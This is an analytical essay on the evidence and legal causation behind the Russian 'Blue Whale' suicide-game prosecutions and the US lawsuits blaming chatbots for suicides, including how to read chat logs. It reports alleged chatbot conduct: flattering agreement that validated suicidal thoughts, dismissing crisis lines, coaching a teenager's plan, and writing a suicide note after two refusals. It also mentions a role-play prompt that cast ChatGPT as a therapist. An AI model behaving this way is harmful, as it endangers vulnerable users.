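The best evidence on the other side comes from Russia, where a man confessed to inciting teenagers to suicide and went to prison for it. Published accounts of his case differ on almost every detail.

In November 2016 the Investigative Committee of Russia announced that administrators had set up eight communities on VKontakte between December 2013 and May 2016. New members took tests to raise their rating and sent in drawings, texts and photographs of self-injury as proof. Administrators expelled anyone who refused, whereas in the later story players who quit received death threats. The committee said it had identified 15 members who had died by suicide and five who had survived an attempt. In another version of the announcement, it said other administrators had testified that Budeikin pushed teenagers towards suicide in private messages. These witnesses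 had an obvious motive to blame someone else, because investigators had just searched their homes.

The investigation did not bear out the claim about those 15 deaths. In early 2017, Budeikin's lawyer told RFE/RL that only one case was still open, and that investigators had expected evidence to emerge but "there has been nothing". He had an interest in saying so, but the verdict partly supported him. The Moscow Times' *Founder of Online 'Blue Whale' Suicide Group Sentenced* quotes a judge's aide as saying that the court found Budeikin guilty of inciting two girls, aged 16 and 17.

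Both girls were alive, according to the investigators' account in Caucasian Knot (2017), a news site that covers the Caucasus. Police persuaded one of them, a 15-year-old from Astrakhan, to give up her plans. The other, born in 2000, attempted suicide in the Tyumen region on 3 June 2016, and doctors saved her life. The judge's aide gave the girls' ages as 16 and 17, which fits these details if she meant their ages at the time of the verdict. New East Digital Archive's *Russian Blue Whale suicide challenge founder gets three-year jail sentence* (2017) gives Chișinău, in Moldova, as a home town, which remains unexplained.

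Budeikin was sentenced to three years and four months in a colony-settlement, the mildest kind of Russian penal colony, according to a court press secretary quoted by Caucasian Knot. Adeane's "three years", dated to 10 May 2017, seems to combine the guilty plea in May with the sentence in July. The Moscow Times reported that Budeikin pleaded guilty to inciting 15 suicides, and other outlets wrote of at least 16 girls. A guilty plea to 15 deaths seems unlikely, because two months earlier his lawyer knew of only one open case. Caucasian Knot links the confession to the girl from Astrakhan, which is much more plausible.

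Budeikin became famous for a November 2016 interview with the site saint-petersburg.ru, in which he apparently confessed to pushing teenagers to their deaths to cleanse society. He put the number at 17, dismissed the figure of 130, and said some people he knew had died without his direct influence. Snopes could not verify any of this. If his friends and his rival are right, he had spent years attracting followers with stories about a deadly sect, so his account of his power over teenagers deserves little weight.

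But some sceptics overstated their case. In May 2017, Georgi Apostolov of Bulgaria's Safer Internet Centre, which had investigated the story, said investigators had found only that Budeikin was a member of Blue Whale groups (NetFamilyNews, 2017). Two months later, a court convicted Budeikin. Because he had pleaded guilty, the court probably tested the evidence less rigorously than it would have in a contested trial, but there is no good reason to dismiss the conviction.

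Investigators dated Budeikin's offences to April and May 2016, and Novaya Gazeta published its article on 16 May. The children the folklorists met were copying a game from the news, but Budeikin started before the article came out, so he can't have been copying it. Snopes also cites a Russian report that administrators had borrowed an online quest with levels, real-world tasks and a countdown clock. A few groups were therefore doing something that involved tasks and talk of death before the press covered it, although nobody has found the 50-day game.

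Budeikin's conviction is consistent with Adeane's statement that nobody had proved a link between the groups and a single suicide, because the two girls he was convicted of inciting both survived. To prove incitement, a prosecutor has to show what the accused wrote and to whom. Tying a death to Budeikin would also require showing that his messages contributed to it. The Investigative Committee had seized devices, could question witnesses, and had publicly claimed 15 deaths. None of those deaths appears in the accounts of the verdict, which is probably the strongest evidence against the original story.

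### Later prosecutions

Most later cases involve people who used the Blue Whale story after it had become famous. In June 2017, Moscow police arrested Ilya Sidorov, a 26-year-old postman. According to NetFamilyNews, he had allegedly posed as a curator to extort more than $400 from a 14-year-old girl, and was arrested before he had persuaded anyone to die by suicide.

The Investigative Committee's Krasnodar branch opened a case about an 11-year-old girl who survived. It found that in February and March 2017 an unidentified person in a "Blue Whale" group had set her tasks, then pressed her to kill herself and threatened to murder her parents if she refused. This closely resembles the game described in the news, and it happened just when the coverage was everywhere. The girl was in the same danger whether the curator was an adult sadist or another child.

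A St Petersburg case is the most serious challenge to the claim that Blue Whale never killed anyone. Meduza's *A St. Petersburg court convicts a teen of inducing her peers to suicide* (2018) reports the conviction of an adolescent, "Elizaveta F.", who confessed. In July and August 2017 she sent another girl material meant to depress her, encouraged her to play Blue Whale, and convinced her to kill herself. Meduza adds that it is unknown whether a second teenager's case "also ended in suicide". The word "also" implies that the first girl died, but Meduza never says so directly, and the sentence of a year's probation with outpatient psychiatric treatment seems light for a death. If she died, this may well be a verified death, since a court would have examined the correspondence and connected it to her. Adeane's statement, published half a year later, would then not hold for every death, though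 it would still hold for the deaths that made the game famous.

Later sentences were much longer. In 2019 a Russian court gave Alexander Glazov six years for inciting teenagers to suicide through dangerous tasks. In 2025 another court sent Ilya Pogiblov, from Novosibirsk, to a maximum-security prison for nine years for creating a "Blue Whale" channel that set its members tasks. NeMoskva (2025) reports that he admitted his guilt and that nobody had been driven to suicide. His sentence was almost three times as long as Budeikin's, so a long sentence is not evidence that anyone died.

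Such prosecutions are rare. In 2017 Russia created the offence of persuading or helping someone to die by suicide. From then until mid-2021 the authorities registered 113 offences and identified 27 offenders, according to official figures in Ekaterina Kot's 2022 dissertation on how to investigate these crimes. In 2018 alone the Investigative Committee received 4,373 reports of suicides and attempts by minors. Kot concludes that most of these crimes stay hidden, but they may also be uncommon, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. They also don't show how many of the 113 offences were connected to Blue Whale.

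### What "no verified deaths" settles

Direct searches undermine the claim that the game existed. No investigator found a 50-task game before 2017, and the folklorists watched the rules appear. The lack of a death linked to the game is almost no evidence against its existence, since people can play a game that kills nobody. From February 2017 onwards, the claim is true in a reduced form. Children and a few adults acted as curators, contacting strangers and setting them tasks from a published list.

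The lack of verified deaths does not weaken the conduct claim. Budeikin's conviction supports it for one administrator in the spring of 2016, and later convictions support it for several imitators, so it would be wrong to dismiss these cases as a hoax.

Nobody has tied any of the 130 deaths to the game, although police had strong reasons to try and had access to devices. This matters most for the contribution claim, but it does not mean that nobody came to harm. The girl in the Tyumen region nearly died, and a court held Budeikin guilty of inciting her. It also does not mean that someone examined all 130 deaths and ruled out the game in each. Berg traced the number, RFE/RL followed up some reported cases, and the folklorists studied living members. If the groups contributed to the suicides of one or two already suicidal teenagers that winter, these methods could have missed it.

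The only evidence on the rate claim is a rough official figure. RFE/RL reports that, by the Russian government's count, 720 minors died by suicide in 2016 and 0.6% of the cases, or about four deaths, had any connection to the internet or social media. Even if Blue Whale had caused all four, the total without it would have been 716, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. But the percentage depends on how investigators classified each death, and an investigator who never read a teenager's messages could easily have recorded a quarrel at home as the only cause.

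## What the chatbot lawsuits allege and what courts require

Russian prosecutors could charge Philipp Budeikin because he had written to two girls himself, but nobody can prosecute a chatbot. Most families who blame one for a death have therefore sued the company behind it, usually in an American civil court. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families in San Francisco were still learning whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible. No court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a user's death so far.

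The claim that chatbots cause suicide predates the lawsuits. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man it called Pierre had died by suicide after six weeks of talking about climate change with "Eliza", a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow had found the conversations and believed that he would still be alive without them. La Libre withheld his real name, which protected the family but made the case hard for others to check.

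| Case and product | Filed | Core allegation | Defendant's answer | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Pierre", Belgium (Chai) | Press report, March 2023 | The chatbot encouraged an anxious man to die | The company said it had added a crisis message | No known lawsuit |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (Character.AI) | October 2024 | Chatbot characters manipulated a 14-year-old, who died by suicide | The chatbot's output is protected speech | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
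| Raine v. OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 26 August 2025 | ChatGPT became a 16-year-old's confidant, and OpenAI did not stop conversations about suicide | OpenAI denies causing the death and says he misused the product | Pending |
| Seven suits against OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 6 November 2025 | OpenAI released a manipulative model too early; four of the seven users died by suicide | OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings | Pending, coordinated with Raine |
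| Carrier v. OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 11 June 2026 | ChatGPT validated a 24-year-old's suicidal thoughts and criticised crisis lines | That version is no longer available, and later ones respond better | Pending |
| North Carolina parents v. Google (Gemini) | Reached federal court in November 2026 | Gemini on a school laptop coached a 13-year-old's plan for suicide | Google's side moved the case out of state court | Pending |
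| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI (ChatGPT) | June and 14 October 2026 | OpenAI presented a harmful product as safe, including for children | OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will add more | Pending in nine state courts |

### The Garcia order and the settlement

Garcia v. Character Technologies produced the first important ruling. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that she sued the company that makes the app, its two founders and Google, which had invested heavily in the company. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, a campaigning legal organisation, argued that his suicide was the predictable result of months of manipulation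 by the app's characters.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The company argued, according to an analysis for AEI, a Washington think tank, that courts have consistently thrown out negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. There are good precedents for this argument. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

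On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). She also allowed the product liability claims, so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google remained a defendant because Garcia had alleged that it took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

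Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is speech, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that it is "at this stage". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman draws attention to the words "at this stage". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss has no automatic right to appeal immediately.

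A motion to dismiss tests whether the plaintiff would have a case if her factual allegations were true. As her order states, Conway therefore had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, including that the chatbot had led to her son's death. No witness testified about that allegation, and no expert was cross-examined on it. A judge would have had to treat a lawsuit over Blue Whale in much the same way if the complaint was detailed enough to be plausible.

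The case then ended without a trial. On 7 January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. The court dismissed the suit because of the settlement, without rejecting Garcia's claims, and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The companies settled several other suits by young users' families at the same time, and Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* notes that these cases included the suicides of two teenagers. It also reports that the Garcia settlement was still pending in late February, when an Orlando law firm was arguing that it was owed a share of the money.

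A settlement is weak evidence that a chatbot caused harm, because a company may have good reason to settle a case it expects to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 90% chance of winning by its own estimate, that losing would cost it $50 million, and that legal fees for the trial would be $6 million, win or lose. Going to trial would then cost it $11 million on average, so settling for $10 million would save money. Bad publicity and the prospect of having to hand over internal documents would make settling even more attractive. A company with a chat log that clearly exonerated it might be less willing to pay, so a settlement may be slight evidence for the family's side. But the public can't infer much from Character.AI and Google's decision to settle without knowing what they expected to happen at trial.

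### The San Francisco cases

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam. They argue, among other things, that OpenAI already had the technology to detect and stop dangerous conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say OpenAI used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not to stop conversations about self-harm. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI disputed their reading of the chat log and attributed the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

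The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits that November for six adults and a 17-year-old. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them (Fortune, 2025). Four of the seven users had died by suicide. The other three say ChatGPT caused them to have delusions and, in two cases, suicidal thoughts.

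In February 2026 a judge grouped these eight cases with four newer ones for joint management. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) called them complex and suspended them until a judge was assigned to the whole group. OpenAI had supported coordination, and the Raines had opposed it. Coordination lets lawyers question a witness once for all twelve cases, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

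The plaintiffs' memorandum supporting that request shows why readers should be careful with legal summaries. It uses the same sentence for all five deaths in the original eight cases, blaming each on harms from ChatGPT that included "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal thoughts. The five were between 16 and 48 years old and presumably had quite different lives. The memorandum also gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and lists wrongful death among the claims of Hannah Madden, who is alive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a law blog post that reproduces the memorandum, warns that such a motion is naturally "a partisan presentation". The errors don't show that the underlying allegations are false, but a journalist who built a table of deaths from this memorandum would copy the errors.

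More suits followed in 2026. Kristie Carrier alleges that her daughter Alice, a web developer in Montreal, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that OpenAI's safety systems never flagged the conversations for human review. The Straits Times also reports that ChatGPT at first told Alice to contact a crisis line or emergency services, and later suggested a crisis line again. According to her mother, when Alice answered that such lines did not help, ChatGPT agreed with her. In July a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

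In October the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI too. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness, that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death (Tech Justice Law (2026)). Ruling out common causes makes the remaining ones more likely. But teenagers hide a good deal from parents and police, and an investigation that finds no cause doesn't show that only one possible cause existed. KQED describes a painting Mathias left, with chains and what looks like a black fence. Like the paintings of the girl in Georgia whose family suspected Blue Whale, it fits several explanations. The chat log is better evidence, because other people can check his father's count of 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions.

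The parents of a 13-year-old girl similarly accuse Google, saying a version of its chatbot Gemini on school-issued laptops led her into a "life-threatening obsession" (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). The defense moved the case from state to federal court in November, which has no bearing on whether the parents are right.

Some of the lawsuits concern deaths other than suicide. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune (2025)). In a related federal case, OpenAI asked the judge to leave the dispute to the state court, and the judge refused in 2026. The ruling was about whether two courts could hear overlapping cases, but readers could easily take the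 headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* to mean that OpenAI had lost an argument about its responsibility.

At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years.

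### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The states' claims mostly differ from the families'. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the primary charge in the October suits as deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Suicide is one example of harm, alongside violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions and poor tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

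In a consumer protection case, a state generally has to show that a company made misleading statements, not that a particular person died because of them. The states could therefore win without a court deciding any contribution claim. The conduct claim might also be enough for much of their case, since it is misleading to sell a chatbot as safe for teenagers if it regularly encourages distressed teenagers to harm themselves.

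The attorneys general coordinated the eight suits and used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, so the suits are not eight separate conclusions about the evidence. The states still had to decide that the case was worth bringing, which gives the suits some weight. But someone who hears that eight states have "found" that ChatGPT coaches people to suicide is in a similar position to the Russian parent who heard the same rumour about paid curators from television, a governor and a head teacher.

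### Who counts the deaths

No public authority seems to keep an official count of deaths caused by chatbots. The existing counts come from lawyers, journalists and volunteers, who each use their own rules for including a case.

The totals that plaintiffs' lawyers cite are counts of lawsuits, so they depend on which families and lawyers decide to sue. When Kristie Carrier sued, her lawyers said that OpenAI already faced 18 similar suits in the California proceeding, from families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it. The "two dozen" at the July hearing also covered people who had harmed themselves in other ways. It would be wrong to count the 12 cases coordinated in February as 12 suicides, because at least three of the plaintiffs were suing over their own injuries, and another case concerned a woman whose son had killed her.

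In November 2025 The New York Times reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The newspaper did not say that ChatGPT caused all of the crises, only that they happened during the conversations.

Volunteers compile Wikipedia's list "Deaths linked to chatbots" from published reports that cite a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, accepts alleged harms in which an AI system is implicated. These rules are useful for finding cases to investigate, but neither requires anyone to have examined the records and found that the chatbot contributed, so the totals are not counts of verified deaths. They also mix different kinds of death. A list of "chatbot deaths" could include the epilepsy patient whose parents sued OpenAI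 in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

Sergey Pestov's count of 130 had the same weakness, since it included deaths because somebody thought there was a connection. But a chatbot lawsuit has a named plaintiff, a case number and a defendant who will dispute it, so other people can check each entry and remove the bad ones. The lists can also miss cases, either because nobody opens the dead person's account or because the family reads the conversations and wants no publicity.

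### How a civil court decides what caused a suicide

To win a wrongful death case, a family has to connect the chatbot's replies to the death in a way the law accepts, however terrible the replies were. The details vary by state, and California's rules matter most here because most of the families are suing there.

Courts usually start by asking whether the person would have died when they did but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. This is "but for" causation, the legal version of the counterfactual test. The comparison depends on what the family says the company did wrong. If the complaint is about design, the court compares what happened with the same conversation with a safer chatbot. If it is about missing warnings, the court considers what would have happened if the user or a parent had received a proper warning, and the family has to show that someone would have heeded it. A parent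 who knew nothing of the conversations might have acted on a warning that a determined 23-year-old would have dismissed. A family could therefore fail on one theory and succeed on the other, over the same death and chat log.

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. In the invented example from earlier, 20 people would die without a chatbot and 30 with one, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death is a third. On those figures alone, all 30 families would lose, even though the chatbot caused ten of the deaths. If there were 45 deaths instead, the chatbot would have caused 25 of them, or 56%, and all 45 families could win, including the 20 whose relatives would have died anyway.

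American courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals, and some have asked for studies showing that exposure more than doubles the risk. A family suing over a chatbot can also use evidence about the individual, such as a chat log in which the person was making plans for the next week until a certain conversation. This evidence can raise the probability that the chatbot caused the harm well above the average, or lower it if the log shows that the person had firmly decided on suicide or self-harm before the chatbot's first troubling reply.

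California juries decide causation by asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause, so a user's earlier depression does not by itself defeat the claim. Conduct generally is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which is the "but for" test. The main exception is for causes that would each have been enough alone. For example, if two careless people start separate fires, and either fire would have burned down the house, neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

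A California jury can also divide responsibility by percentages. It might find that OpenAI's design was a substantial factor in a death, but that the user had ignored warnings and evaded safeguards, and that the company should therefore pay only part of the damages. OpenAI's misuse argument in the Raine case could reduce an award in this way without defeating the claim.

### Suicide as an intervening act

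Even if a family shows that a suicide would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, the defendant may not be liable. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which breaks the chain of legal responsibility between that conduct and the death. The rule rests partly on the moral idea that people are responsible for their own choices and partly on a practical concern. Without some limit, an employer who dismissed someone unfairly or a partner who ended a relationship cruelly might be liable for a suicide that followed.

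Courts have made several exceptions, including one for cases where the defendant's wrong produced a mental state in which the person could not choose freely, such as a delusion or an impulse they could not resist. This may explain why the plaintiffs' memorandum mentions "AI-related delusional disorder" in every death. If ChatGPT caused a psychosis and the psychosis led to the suicide, the death looks less like a free choice. But showing that a particular user had a delusional disorder takes medical records, or at least a psychiatrist's careful reading of what the person wrote, and a lawyer's need for the exception is not evidence of one.

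Intent to harm can also preserve the chain of causation. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intentionally causes another person serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide, even if the victim understood what they were doing. The family has to show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. This exception would fit a malicious curator well but is hard to apply to a software company like OpenAI, because few people think it wanted its customers to suffer.

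A third route depends on the relationship. Jails, psychiatric hospitals and treating doctors can have a duty to prevent suicide, and if they fail, they can't easily excuse the failure by pointing to the act they were supposed to prevent. The Raines' complaint describes ChatGPT as having moved into "the role of confidant and therapist", and Kristie Carrier uses similar words. These descriptions have emotional force, and they also help the families argue that OpenAI owed its users more care than the maker of an ordinary product would. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), however, the California Supreme Court refused to impose a duty to prevent suicide on church counsellors who had talked to a suicidal young man. OpenAI's lawyers can argue that if a pastor who knows someone is suicidal has no such duty, there is even less reason to impose one on the maker of a text generator. The families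 can answer that the pastors in Nally weren't selling a product to hundreds of millions of people.

Four of the families in the first group of suits also rely on a California criminal law against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, also allege manslaughter. In a civil case, breaking a law that protects people from this kind of harm can help establish negligence, but the family still has to prove that the violation caused the death. The word "deliberately" is also a difficulty. The court in McCollum rejected a similar argument because nobody at the record company had intended that particular young man to die.

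### Commonwealth v. Carter

In one well-known case, an American court treated a person's words as the cause of someone else's suicide. Michelle Carter was 17 in July 2014, when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died in Massachusetts at 18. He had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before. The two had rarely met in person and communicated mostly by text message. In the days before his death, Carter repeatedly urged him to go through with his plan and criticized him for delaying.

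A judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, in a trial without a jury. He found that Roy had stopped the attempt because he was frightened, and that Carter, on the phone with him, had told him to resume it. She then did nothing to get help, although she knew he was in danger. The judge reasoned that Roy had interrupted his own course of action by stopping and that Carter's instruction restarted it, so he treated that instruction, rather than all her messages, as the cause of death. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in February 2019 and rejected her free-speech defence, holding that the state may punish reckless pressure that overcomes a person's will to live.

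Carter's case shows that a victim's earlier depression, earlier suicide attempts and own final act do not always rule out another person as a cause. But a court may demand strong evidence. Prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and the judge relied on a specific moment when Roy had changed his mind and Carter changed it back. A turning point like this helps show that someone's conduct contributed to a death, not just that it was appalling.

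The evidence for this moment was less solid than the fame of the case suggests. The phone call was not recorded, and the court knew what Carter had said mainly from a text message she sent to a friend about two months later. Her lawyers argued that the message was unreliable, which was a reasonable objection because people do exaggerate their own part in dramatic events. The same doubt applies to Budeikin's interview. The appeal judges thought other evidence supported the message well enough.

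Other American courts have been more protective of speech. In State v. Melchert-Dinkel (2014), a man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and encouraged strangers to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of the state's law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but kept the ban on assisting one. A curator who only encouraged a player to kill themselves might therefore be guilty in Massachusetts but not in Minnesota, even if both courts agreed on the facts and the effect of the messages.

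### When a product wrote the words

If ChatGPT had sent a user the same words that Carter said to Roy, at the same moment, the effect might be just as bad and the case for "but for" causation just as strong. But legal responsibility would have to be established differently. Carter knew that Roy was in danger while she was speaking to him, and a court could judge her state of mind. Normally, no OpenAI employee would have known that the conversation was taking place, so the family would have to find fault in earlier decisions, such as how the company trained the model, what it tested and when it released it.

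This adds a step to the causal argument. The family has to show that a properly designed chatbot would have replied differently, and that this reply would have prevented the death. Each may be likely on its own while the combination is not. In a hypothetical case with an 80% chance that a safer design would have changed the reply, and a 60% chance that the changed reply would then have saved the person, the chance that the bad design caused the death is 48%, just short of what a civil court requires. In Carter's case only the second step had to be shown, because she only had to say something else or stay silent.

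Foreseeability may be easier to prove against a company than against Carter, whose lawyers could argue about what a troubled 17-year-old understood. OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' memorandum, and in a group that large some people are bound to be suicidal on any given day. The company can hardly claim that it could not foresee conversations with suicidal users, even if it could not know who they would be. It is harder to decide what the company should have done, since a safeguard that catches more users in danger will usually also interrupt more users who are writing a novel, studying psychology, or grieving.

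A court also has to decide whether the replies are speech, a product or some of each. Judge Conway's distinction between the design of an app and the ideas in it works for features such as age checks, reminders that the character isn't real, or a memory that stores intimate details, but it is less clear for the replies themselves. If a chatbot tells a user that nobody would miss them, the family will call this a product defect, and the company's lawyers can say that the family is objecting to an idea. The Garcia case settled before any appeals court had addressed the question.

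A court could decide a case without determining whether the chatbot contributed to the death. OpenAI could win because the court considers the replies protected speech or finds that the company had no duty to prevent a suicide, even if the conduct claim and the contribution claim are both true. A family that wins at trial will have better evidence, because both parties will have had the chance to examine the log and question the experts. Even then, the jury will only have found that the chatbot more likely than not played a substantial part in one death.

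Some plaintiffs want court orders as well as damages. Kristie Carrier is asking for one that would require OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically. Whether such a rule would save lives depends on what thousands of other people would do when ChatGPT stopped replying, and evidence about her daughter can't show that.

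## What a chat log can and cannot show

The families suing OpenAI can quote ChatGPT because the conversations survived. Nobody produced a comparable record for most of the deaths blamed on Blue Whale.

An authentic and complete chat log can show that a conversation took place and what the chatbot said, including how its replies changed and whether it directed the person to help. To judge whether the chatbot contributed to a suicide or self-harm, a reader also needs to know when the person's suicidal thoughts first appeared and what else was happening in their life. No single log can support a claim about how often this happens.

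Sophie Rottenberg's ChatGPT log is a useful example because her parents decided not to sue, so no lawyer chose the excerpts. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her best friend asked to see her laptop months later and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation. Her mother, Laura Reiley, gave the log to NPR, which showed it to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts.

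### Is the log authentic and complete?

Screenshots are the weakest evidence of a conversation, because anyone can crop one, and a user can get a chatbot to write strange things by asking for them first. A full export from the account is better, especially if the copy on the person's device matches the copy on the company's servers, since a forger would have to change both. Someone also has to check who was typing, because another person may have used the phone.

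The bigger problem is usually that a log is incomplete. Rottenberg used a popular prompt from Reddit that instructed ChatGPT to act as her therapist, and in her log it introduces itself as "Harry, your personal therapist". Perhaps ChatGPT should have declined the role, but a reader who saw only the reply would misunderstand how the role-play began, and might think a company was passing off its chatbot as a clinician.

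Other gaps are harder to notice. A ChatGPT user can edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply, and the screen then shows only one version of the conversation. The person may also have had a second account or used another chatbot. Users can delete chats too, and in 2025 OpenAI's stated policy was to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Adam Raine died that April and his parents sued in August, so any chats he had deleted could have been gone by then. Such gaps could favour either side, because the missing messages could be the chatbot's worst replies or its best.

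### When did suicidal thoughts first appear?

A log shows when someone first told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, which may be long after the thoughts began. In early autumn 2024, Rottenberg asked ChatGPT for a morning routine that would help her feel "emotionally regulated". She also told it that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery. If she asked for the routine first, that order would be consistent with the chatbot making her worse, but equally consistent with her illness getting worse anyway while she became more willing to mention it.

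### What did the chatbot reply, and did its replies change?

When Rottenberg disclosed her suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT called her brave and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, writing down what triggered the thoughts, and keeping the number for the American crisis line, 988, to hand. Most of this is standard advice. Whiteside criticizes ChatGPT for responding to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind. Whiteside would first have asked about the suicidal thoughts, including when they had started that day and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist.

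A keyword search can find a harmful sentence in a chat log, but not a question that the chatbot should have asked but didn't. Noticing that omission takes an expert, and an expert who knows that the user died may judge the replies more harshly. A fairer test would mix logs from users who died with logs from suicidal users who survived, and ask experts to assess the replies without knowing which users had died.

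ChatGPT's replies also changed. It refused twice when Rottenberg asked it to write a suicide note, but wrote one the third time. OpenAI has acknowledged a general problem of this kind. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes an August 2025 blog post in which the company warned that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

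But a refusal followed by compliance doesn't prove that the safeguards had weakened, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT refuses such a request 80% of the time, however long the conversation has lasted. Someone who asks three times would then have about a 49% chance of getting at least one note. The company has a serious safety problem either way, but the remedies differ. Shorter conversations would help if the safeguards weaken over time, but not if the chatbot fails at random, because a user could get the same result by asking again in a new chat.

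### Did it point to help, and what else was happening?

ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the line. Her phone records might show whether she did, but the chat log would show it only if she mentioned it there.

Most of the evidence about the rest of her life is also outside the log. She had left her job, was sleeping badly and had physical health problems. Her parents had taken her in, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had helped her find a therapist. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew that she was suicidal. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have confided more in other people and might be alive. Reiley is comparing what happened with a life without the chatbot, while Whiteside's criticism compares it with the same conversations and better replies. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of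 being ill, so she might have hidden her thoughts even without ChatGPT. Or telling ChatGPT may have relieved her just enough that she never told anyone else, and the log is consistent with either explanation.

### The Raine logs

OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents draw opposite conclusions from the same chat log. The *Raine v. OpenAI* complaint (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and first mentioned suicide to it in December. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if nobody had searched his devices.

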